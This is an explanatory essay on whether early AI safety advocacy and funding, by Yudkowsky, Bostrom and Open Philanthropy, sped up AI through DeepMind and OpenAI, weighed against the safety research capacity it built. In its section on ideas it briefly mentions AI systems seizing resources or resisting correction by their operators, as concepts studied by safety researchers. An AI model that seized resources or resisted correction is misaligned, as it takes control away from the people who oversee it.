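# The net effect of early AI safety field-building: faster AI weighed against added safety capacity

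## What is being weighed, and what counts as early field-building?

AI safety field-building means drawing people, money and attention to the problem of making advanced AI safe, rather than working on the problem itself. A small group of writers, philosophers and donors began doing this around 2000, when very few computer scientists thought the problem deserved a career. They won over researchers and funders, and also reached people who later started, financed or worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. Their efforts may therefore have brought dangerous AI closer while also building the capacity to make AI safe, and people in and around the field still disagree about which effect was larger.

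Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the puzzle most plainly on 3 February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of the early advocates, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do more or less everything a human mind can. Altman's reasons, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces with the post, were that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far from respectable, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Ellen Huet's article in Bloomberg's technology newsletter that March, reprinted in Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023).

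Huet raised the possibility that Altman was mocking Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades trying to prevent what Altman was now thanking him for. Yudkowsky said he could not tell, and Altman declined to comment. Whether or not Altman was sincere, he would count faster progress toward AGI as an achievement, while Yudkowsky would count it as a harm. Altman had written in December 2022 that the benefits of AGI would be well worth its "scary moments". Yudkowsky expects AI that surpasses humans, if anyone builds it with present methods, to kill everyone. He said on a podcast in early 2023 that he had cried by himself late at night after OpenAI's creation.

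Some of what Altman wrote can be checked. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of Kevin Roose's New York Times profile. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Roose repeats that Yudkowsky was critical to its founding, as does the reviewer Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, but both are quoting Altman, so they add no independent evidence. Huet's own reporting supports a smaller claim, that Yudkowsky helped convince Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman in 2015, to take the risk seriously. Nobody has measured whether Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else", and Altman's own company is another candidate, having released ChatGPT two months before he wrote the post.

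### The early field, 2000 to 2020

Yudkowsky, who left school after eighth grade and taught himself computer science, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute first aimed to speed up AI, but he came to fear that a machine cleverer than its makers would be very hard to control. In 2005 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and the institute turned to what he called friendly AI, whose goals would fit human values. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, initially with Stanford University and with funding from Thiel. The institute was still small in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold its name and the summit, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

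The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term prospects. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument about AI to a general audience. Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, in 2009. A year later he began a long Harry Potter fan fiction serial that he hoped would teach its readers to reason better. Roose writes that he still routinely meets employees of leading AI companies who tell him the serial inspired their choice of career.

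Much of the money, and many of the recruits, came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces it to two small Oxford nonprofits: Giving What We Can, which in 2009 began asking people to commit a substantial part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which began offering career advice two years later. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It gave MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years.

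By July 2020 the arguments about AI risk had prompted millions of dollars in giving and "lots of career changes", according to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the Future of Humanity Institute's introduction to an interview with one of its research fellows. The end of 2020 is a reasonable cutoff for the early period. Several senior people left OpenAI then to found Anthropic, in part because they took the risk of catastrophe more seriously than OpenAI's leaders did, and after that the field becomes hard to separate from the industry.

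### The two sides of the account

An AI timeline is the expected date at which AI reaches a stated level, usually the ability to do most of what skilled people do. A speed-up is how much earlier that date comes because of some action. If AI would have reached the level in June 2040 but a company's work brings the date forward to January 2040, the speed-up is five months. Founding a company two years earlier does not produce a two-year speed-up, because rivals are working too and the date may depend on things the company does not control, such as the supply of chips. Speed-ups come from capabilities work, which is any work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the motive.

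On the other side stands safety capacity: the people, teams, ideas and policy attention available for making AI safe.

People are the easiest thing to count, but also the easiest to miscount. Roose reports that some of the young readers Yudkowsky inspired went to work at MIRI, while others took jobs across the technology industry, at companies like OpenAI and Google. Counting everyone the field moved therefore gives a much larger number than counting safety researchers, and some of the difference should be counted as speeding up AI.

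Teams matter separately because a researcher needs colleagues, a salary, computers and, for much present-day work, access to the most capable models, which the frontier companies have. A safety team inside such a company can do experiments that MIRI could not have done when it worked out of four apartments, but the company that funds the team also trains the next, more powerful system.

Some of the ideas now sound like common sense to people who think about AI. One is orthogonality, the claim that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so an AI does not become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. Another is instrumental convergence, the claim that a capable system pursuing almost any goal may take harmful steps to achieve it, such as seizing resources. In 2015 MIRI researchers were working on corrigibility, the design of an AI that does not resist correction by its operators.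 Ideas like these can also attract people to superhuman AI, since anyone who argues that it would be dangerous has to argue that it is possible. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, set out their case in a book, and Transformer's *Book Review* of it says the warnings proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating".

Policy attention came late. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or some similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety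 research to have more priority. If such attention ever leads governments or companies to slow AI down, the delay would offset some of the earlier speed-up. It is unclear from the survey, though, whether the respondents' worry came from the early advocates or from watching the systems improve.

### Counterfactuals and replaceability

Choosing between those explanations requires asking what would have happened without the advocates. The effect of any action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual.

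A physics student might read an essay about AI risk and become a safety researcher. If she would otherwise have stayed in physics, the essay added one safety researcher. If she was about to take a job training large AI models, the essay also removed someone from capabilities work, so it did more good than adding one safety researcher. But she might leave safety research after three years and spend the rest of her career making a frontier company's models more capable. If she would otherwise have stayed in physics, the essay has then probably added more to capabilities than to safety. In all three cases, an observer would at first see only that a physics student read the essay and became a safety researcher.

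Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon after. If an engineer turns down a job at a frontier company on grounds of conscience, and six weeks later the company hires someone nearly as good, the company has lost six weeks of one engineer's work and a small difference in skill. Musk used this reasoning in August 2021 when he was asked how a humanoid robot served Tesla's mission: "And if we don't, someone else would" (Fortune, 2023). He didn't say when. Tesla's decision hardly matters if someone else would have built the robot a month later, but it matters a great deal if that would have taken another ten years.

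He also left out who would develop AGI. According to Digital Journal's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), OpenAI's backers started it partly because they feared that AI would end up in the hands of Google, which they did not trust with it. Without OpenAI, AGI might have come somewhat later, with Google alone in the lead. Comparing that world with the actual one means judging who develops AGI as well as when it arrives.

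Defenders of the early field often argue that it sped up AI less than it seems, because somebody would have founded an AGI company anyway. To be consistent, they have to apply the same test to the safety gains, since somebody might have raised the alarm anyway. The two discounts may differ in size. Investors pay people to build AI, but in 2005 almost nobody would pay a person to worry about it, which is one reason to think the warnings were harder to replace than the companies. A critic can answer that the warnings would have come unprompted once AI systems became impressive.

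### Narrow and broad scope

People who argue about "early field-building" often mean different things by it. The narrow sense covers only programmes that aimed to recruit or fund safety researchers, such as MIRI's research posts, career advice from 80,000 Hours, and grants for alignment research (work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend). The broad sense adds every company whose founders were influenced by safety advocates, and everything those companies went on to do.

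Invented numbers can illustrate how much the net effect depends on what counts as early field-building. Suppose the recruiting programmes produced 300 safety researchers and accidentally sped up AI by one month, while the companies produced another 200 safety researchers and sped it up by another twelve months. Suppose also that 50 added safety researchers offset one month of speed-up.

| Scope | Safety researchers gained | Months of speed-up | Researchers needed to make up the lost time | Balance |
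|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 300 | 1 | 50 | +250 |
| Broad | 500 | 13 | 650 | −150 |

The two rows use the same history and exchange rate but give opposite results. On the broad scope, the balance is positive if fewer than about 38 researchers make up for a month (500 divided by 13). On the narrow scope, it stays positive up to 300. Between those figures, the choice of scope alone determines whether the balance is positive, before anyone looks at evidence about what the early advocates caused. Mixing the scopes can produce larger errors. With these numbers, counting the companies' speed-up but not their safety staff gives −350, and counting the staff but not the speed-up gives +450.

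One argument for the narrow scope is that it covers what the advocates chose and could control. Yudkowsky did not ask anyone to found OpenAI, and he grieved when they did. Recruiting programmes also have budgets and results that a donor can compare. Advocates of the broad scope can reply that the net effect includes unintended results, so if the companies would not have existed without the advocates, they count as part of the advocates' effect. Alexander points out that the company leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies. He means this as a rebuttal to cynics who think the warnings are marketing, but it also helps the broad reading, which requires the leaders' beliefs to have come before the companies. It does not show that the leaders got those beliefs from the advocates.

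"Influenced" is also a loose word. Transformer describes Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as an avid reader of Yudkowsky, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped to start. Reading someone's essays is a much weaker link than the meeting with Thiel, which Yudkowsky arranged himself, though that meeting had nothing to do with recruiting safety researchers. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is hard to classify because a funder worried about AI risk deliberately gave it to a company that was building AI. The starting date is also unclear, because the Singularity Institute spent its first years trying to hasten AI, and it is odd to call that safety field-building. A sensible middle course is to count what the advocates and their funders did directly, including the introduction and the grant, and only a share of what the companies did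 afterwards, though the size of that share is disputed.

### Past field-building and more of it now

Whether early field-building did good is a separate question from whether more of it would do good now, though people often conflate the two. In 2008 so few people took AGI seriously that one persuasive writer could supply a large part of the discussion, to an audience talented enough to build it. Today the frontier companies pursue AGI openly, so persuading one more person will probably speed AI up much less. Someone who accepts this can think the early work was a disaster and still want to expand the field. Others think recruiting independent-minded people who think hard about where AI is heading still speeds AI up, because such people still set the direction that other researchers follow.

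The record is still useful as evidence, for instance about how often recruits move from safety into capabilities work. But someone who thinks poorly of how the field grew need not want to stop it. Ben Garfinkel, the research fellow in the 2020 interview, thought the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers that depended on them, but he still supported the field's continued growth.

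Someone can also approve of past field-building and oppose more of it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should now take the lead. That complaint is about who recruits today and where their loyalties lie, so it would be just as strong if Yudkowsky had never introduced anyone to Thiel.

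## How did early AI risk advocates influence the founding and funding of DeepMind and OpenAI?

Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel is the clearest link between the early advocates and a frontier company. Most of the other links are harder to establish. Some of the evidence comes from records made at the time, such as emails and grant announcements. Some comes from participants' recollections years later, often with a reputation or a lawsuit at stake. The rest is inference from who knew whom and what happened next. Even a well-documented link may have mattered little if it was easy to replace.

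### DeepMind

Of DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, Legg was closest to the AI risk advocates. In 2008 he finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and won a research prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he said AI was the risk that worried him most this century. The advocates probably did not give him the ambition to build AGI, which he has traced to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to superhuman AI, also helped start the Singularity Summit, so the two influences are hard to separate. But someone with Legg's interests would probably have gone into AGI research even without reading Yudkowsky.

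Hassabis met Legg at an AI safety lecture, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Mallaby about his new history of DeepMind. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the story is probably Hassabis's own recollection. The lecture may not have mattered much, because both men were researchers at the same small institute at University College London and would very likely have met there anyway.

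The advocates made the most difference through funding. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis has often said that he knew Thiel had been a strong chess player, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked about chess instead of making a pitch, and Thiel asked him back. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became DeepMind's first major investor. Keach Hagey tells the story in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, and WIRED ran an excerpt under a headline crediting Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky with launching the AI revolution. The investment is documented and several participants recall the introduction, but the headline's causal claim is a large inference.

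Yudkowsky's personal introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel was easy to replace, since they were already at a conference Thiel supported and someone else there could have introduced them. The conference and Thiel's existing interest in AGI were harder to replace. Very few investors in 2010 would have backed a London company with no product and a plan to build AGI. In Shortform's podcast summary *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Mallaby credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, with championing the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end.

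By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book. The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone would have considered AI too mainstream in 2012. But if Thiel was even roughly right, other investors were becoming interested within about two years of his first investment. So without the advocates, DeepMind would plausibly have started later or smaller. It is less plausible that Hassabis, who had already founded a video game company, would have given up.

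Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, sought him out, and later invested in DeepMind and joined its board. He has said he wanted someone worried about safety to be close to the company. This is the strongest case of Yudkowsky's writing leading to a DeepMind investment, though it rests on Tallinn's account of his own motives. Other investors could have supplied his money, at least by 2012, but few of them would have used a board seat to raise the risk of human extinction.

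Musk also invested in DeepMind, but some of the influence ran from DeepMind to him. According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk met Hassabis in 2012 and told him that humanity needed a colony on Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that a dangerous AI could follow people there. Musk later said he put money into DeepMind largely to keep an eye on it. If these recollections are right, Hassabis did at least as much as any essay to make Musk fear AI, and the advocates contributed to their conversation only indirectly, through the introduction to Thiel that had helped to fund DeepMind.

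Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis was unenthusiastic about the sale, but the company was short of money and he disliked how much time he had to spend raising it. Facebook was also interested, and Isaacson writes that Musk and Nosek tried to put together a bid to keep DeepMind away from Google. Some large technology company would probably have bought DeepMind even if no one involved had heard of AI risk.

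The safety argument did affect the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google. According to TBPN Digest, Google agreed that DeepMind's technology would not go into weapons and that an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI. Google would have had no reason to offer this to founders without safety concerns. The terms proved weaker than they sounded, and Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has not fully kept the military commitment. Hassabis told Mallaby that he himself was doing well as an inventor of AI but badly as a steward of it.

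### OpenAI

Two of OpenAI's founders, Musk and Altman, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before OpenAI was founded. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, in a post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These public posts show what the two men had read and were willing to say, but the claim that the book changed what they did is an inference. Musk had invested in DeepMind and worried about it before the book came out.

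In January 2015, between those two posts, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and their critics. Until then, researchers who thought AI risk was nonsense and advocates who thought the researchers were reckless had hardly spoken to each other. Hassabis, Yudkowsky, Soares and Musk attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, a Google machine learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI that December. They talked for three days with no reporters present. At the end, Musk promised $10 million for the first grant programme on AI safety research. *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, includes interviews with both Tegmark and Bostrom about the conference.

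Musk and Sutskever both attended the Puerto Rico meeting eleven months before they helped start OpenAI, but neither Tegmark nor Bostrom describes anyone planning a company there. Tegmark recalls agreement on avoiding a race. Many participants, along with Altman, who had not been in Puerto Rico, later signed principles that included a commitment to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. There is also a simpler explanation for how Sutskever joined OpenAI. Greg Brockman has described a dinner in Menlo Park in the summer of 2015 at which he, Altman, Musk and Sutskever discussed starting a lab. The documented financial result of the Puerto Rico meeting is money for safety research. Yudkowsky has since argued that OpenAI's launch wrecked the cooperative spirit that had begun to form.

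The best evidence about OpenAI's founding is a set of emails made public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, which claimed that its leaders had betrayed a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, presents them in order. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup incubator he then ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

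By June Altman had a plan for a group of seven to ten people, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He suggested a governing board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy. In November, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

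These messages confirm that worry about dangerous AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, not a story the founders made up afterwards. They do not confirm Altman's 2023 remark that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision. Altman mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom in his opening message, and both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publish some emails and leave out others. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued that AI could be catastrophic, and in that message Altman added that nobody could stop it and that Google was the wrong company to lead. Together, these three claims were a reason to start a lab, though someone who accepted only the first might well have tried to slow AI down.

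Musk has often traced the distrust of Google to his arguments with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He used to stay at Page's house, where the two would argue about AI into the night. Musk thought Page wanted a "digital god" and cared too little about safety, and he says Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans over machines. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that this was why OpenAI existed. Accounts of the quarrel conflict. Isaacson dates it to 2013, while The New York Times placed it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If the Times is right, the quarrel came two months after Altman's first email and could not have prompted it.

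Musk's distrust of DeepMind is well documented. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of achieving its goal was likely to pass 10% within two or three years, and he urged his colleagues to work with "a high sense of urgency". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him saying that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Altman thought DeepMind was competing just as hard, and told Musk that it was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the new lab.

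This affects the advocates' share of responsibility, because they helped DeepMind get its first funding. If DeepMind had been smaller or founded later, Musk would have had less to fear. But Altman's first email mentions Google, not DeepMind, and Google had other strong AI researchers, including Sutskever. Without DeepMind, a rival lab still seems plausible, though less urgent.

Whether Musk and Altman would have started an AGI lab without the advocates' arguments is uncertain. Readers of the email archive have disagreed about a related question, whether the quarrel between Musk and Page was decisive. One thinks it was, and that clearer conversations between the two men could have prevented the damage. Another thinks many other quarrels could have had the same effect, because men like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone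 else. The second view seems closer to the truth about the quarrel, but it is a weaker argument that the advocates didn't matter, because they had spent years making the case that AGI *was* the most important thing in the world. Altman might have reached that conclusion anyway, since DeepMind's sale had already shown that serious buyers were interested in AGI. A lab with OpenAI's talent could then have appeared a few years later as an ordinary company, but it seems less likely that anyone would have started it as a nonprofit with safety in its bylaws.

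OpenAI's early funding was easier to replace than the idea behind it. By OpenAI's account, Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, and Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total was somewhat more than the original plan but a small fraction of the announced sum, and Musk supplied less than a third of it. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he gave $38 million. Musk's money alone probably did not decide whether OpenAI could exist. His name and the billion-dollar figure may have mattered more by persuading researchers to turn down Google, though that is an inference.

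The lawsuit has not settled these questions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, so the court never examined how far fear of AI, or the people who spread it, had led to OpenAI. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an Oakland jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

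### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the best documented and most deliberate of these links. The foundation gave $30 million over three years from March 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said its aim was influence. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI and thought the extra money would matter less. OpenAI was already fifteen months old when the grant began, so the grant cannot have caused its founding, though people who argue that the advocates created OpenAI sometimes cite it.

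The grant was worth more to OpenAI in 2017 than it looks now. That July, Sutskever told Musk that expanding from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. The grant's $10 million a year would have covered more than half of that. If OpenAI's donation figures include the whole grant, it made up roughly a fifth of everything the nonprofit raised.

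But OpenAI would probably have found the money elsewhere without the grant. When Musk was asked for more computing power that June, he replied that they should find the cheapest way to make sure it was not a constraint. Microsoft was investing by 2019, and $30 million was small by comparison. OpenAI might have had an uncomfortable year in between, since Musk left the board in early 2018. The board seat was much harder to replace. Another donor might have taken one, but probably not a donor whose main interest was the risk of catastrophe.

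Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set useful precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. His defence of OpenAI relies on the assumption that a similar company would have existed without it. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had done net harm, and said the grant was a separate matter because much of its purpose was to gain a say in OpenAI's early decisions.

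Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, went further that year and said the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made, judged by its counterfactual effect. He argued that the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence, at a trivial cost for so rich a foundation, and that OpenAI had put more emphasis on alignment as a result. His main concern was that the grant had served as an endorsement and led effective altruists to take jobs there. He thought people with such motives had sped up AI by six months to three years, which he said was more than most people he talked to believed. He did not hold the grant responsible for most of them being there, and he guessed their presence had been good on balance, although he did not think the capabilities work was good on its own.

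Critics replied that he had underrated the harm of speeding up the race. One defender argued that the grant would have been an excellent trade if it had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Greenblatt himself thought the first number far too low. A critic said he would instinctively refuse the same 5% if it came with a 0.1% speed-up, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change his mind. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement of either quantity.

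In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over the next four years, and one commentator said this showed the grant had paid off. Another pointed out that the computing power used for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be less than 0.1% of the supply in 2027. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that was to use that computing power.

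In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Karnofsky had left the board by then, but Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the four directors who voted for the firing. People still dispute how much safety had to do with it. Before the outcome was clear, one participant in the debate over the grant thought the firing might prove a major blunder, with a smaller but real chance of being among the best decisions anyone ever made. Altman was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. Open Philanthropy's money had bought a say in how OpenAI was run, but by 2023 the directors could not remove its chief executive against the wishes of its employees and investors.

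## Would deep learning have advanced as fast after 2012 without AI risk advocacy?

Even if DeepMind and OpenAI owed their start to the advocates, this sped up AI only to the extent that the two companies moved ahead of everyone else. Google, Facebook, Nvidia and many universities were also working on deep learning. If they would have reached the same results within a few weeks, the advocates hardly sped up AI, though they changed who built it. If they would have gone on labelling photographs and translating web pages for another ten years, the advocates sped it up a great deal. The few people who have estimated the total speed-up mostly put it between six months and four years, and none of them seems to have derived the estimate from data.

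### Why much of the progress would have come anyway

In September 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right answer was missing from the top five guesses of their neural network, AlexNet, for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it in under a week on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards. AI risk advocates had nothing to do with this result, which came more than two years before Sutskever went to the Puerto Rico conference.

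Other groups were close. IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, was training similar networks on graphics cards in 2011. In July 2012 Google published a network that learned from unlabelled images. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that this network took slightly more computation to train than AlexNet.

Large companies then invested quickly. Google bought the Toronto team's start-up in March 2013, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun that December. By 2015 Google was running neural networks on chips it had designed itself, and Nvidia was adapting its products to meet the new demand. These companies wanted better search, speech recognition and photo tagging, and they didn't need a theory of superintelligence to justify the expense. LeCun never accepted the advocates' arguments, and *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, an essay on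 LessWrong, cites him as someone they had still not convinced in 2024.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, is the best available measure of how fast the field was growing. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 4.4-fold a year across notable models since 2010, doubling about every five and a half months. Most of the increase came from higher spending and the rest from better chips. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly forty million times as many.

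Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* fitted several curves to training compute data from 2010 to May 2024. For notable models, a steady exponential fit about as well as curves with a bend or a jump, so the data give no clear sign that growth accelerated after OpenAI's founding in 2015. Among the ten largest models at any time, growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Training compute for the top models grew about fivefold a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about sevenfold at Meta, though the margins of error overlap.

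In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the most important design since AlexNet. It is a network in which every word in a passage can draw directly on every other word, and they built it for translation. All of today's leading language models descend from it.

Generative pretraining is a less clear-cut case. Developers train a model to predict the next word in a huge quantity of ordinary text, then adapt it to particular tasks with a little extra training. OpenAI's GPT-1 established the method in June 2018. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, attributes GPT-1 mainly to Alec Radford and Sutskever in *What just happened?* (2026), his history of alignment researchers' part in advancing AI. Neither man was a risk advocate, but they did the work at a company that the advocates may have helped create.

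Other labs were doing similar work. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published ELMo four months before GPT-1. Like GPT-1, ELMo was pretrained on ordinary text before being applied to specific tasks. Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, came four months after GPT-1. In November 2018, Google Brain reported a transformer that predicted the next word and had 4.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced the following February, had about a third as many. Without OpenAI, pretraining would probably have arrived a few months later at most.

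### Who would have paid for scale?

The argument that deep learning would have advanced more slowly rests mainly on funding and willingness to take risks. By 2019 several companies had what they needed to build a very large language model, but only OpenAI scaled up so quickly, increasing training compute 160-fold in the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Before then, most of the largest training runs were for games and images. Epoch AI found that language models caught up with the overall frontier in training compute only around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release.

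OpenAI made this bet because some of its leaders believed, as few others did, that AGI was near and that they could reach it through scale. Ngo recalls that around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote a long document, never released, arguing that computing power mattered most. Ngo thinks almost nobody at DeepMind in 2019 except Shane Legg was sympathetic to a colleague's forecast of AGI in about six years. Legg had set up a team to work directly on AGI, but it struggled to hire research scientists because few wanted to focus on AGI.

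Belief in AGI was not enough to make a lab pursue large language models. DeepMind's founders believed in AGI before OpenAI existed, yet they paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Demis Hassabis thought that language without experience of the world was of limited value, and DeepMind's AGI team was training agents in a simulated world where they could hunt and eat each other. DeepMind began a serious push on language models only after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued for it. Meanwhile, Google Brain and Nvidia, where fewer people talked about AGI, were training larger language models than DeepMind was. OpenAI also had to believe that language was the route to AGI, and nothing in the advocates' writings of the 2000s suggested that.

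### Hao and Ngo on inevitability

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao argues that the company's course was far from inevitable. She says the enormous cost of its models and the race it set off "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did", because of OpenAI's billionaire founders, its unusual ideology, and Sam Altman's drive, connections and talent for raising money. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, a summary of her argument, reports that she compares AI development to crossing a forest, which Silicon Valley chose to bulldoze straight through although a winding path would also have reached the other side.

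Ngo replies that Hao is wrong to think only OpenAI could have produced large language models, because she does not take Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, though people often use the name loosely for the falling price of computing. If computing keeps getting cheaper, a project that needed a visionary investor in 2020 would need only an ordinary research budget some years later.

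According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. A rough estimate can assume that the same rate applied earlier, and that Google never spent more on a training run than it did on Meena, a chatbot that Google Brain described in January 2020. On those assumptions, Google could have trained a model of GPT-3's size in about September 2022, a little over two years after OpenAI did, but could not have trained one of GPT-4's size until about 2033.

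So cheaper chips alone would have produced GPT-3 fairly soon, but GPT-4 much later. Ngo is probably right that large language models did not depend on OpenAI. Hao has a better case about the spending and the race, which cheaper chips do not explain. I would not go as far as "only", though, and the evidence on cost does not support it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, a small sum that Google, Microsoft or Facebook could have decided to spend.

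The advocates are also less responsible under Hao's argument than they first appear. Of the causes she lists, only the ideology could have come from them in large part. Altman's ability to raise money, for example, had nothing to do with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Ways of estimating what would have happened

Trend extrapolation is a way to check whether growth after an event departs from its earlier path. Epoch AI found in earlier data that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest. Applying those rates to GPT-3 from mid-2020 predicts a largest model trained with between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. This is decent evidence that the scale of training stayed roughly on trend between 2020 and 2023.

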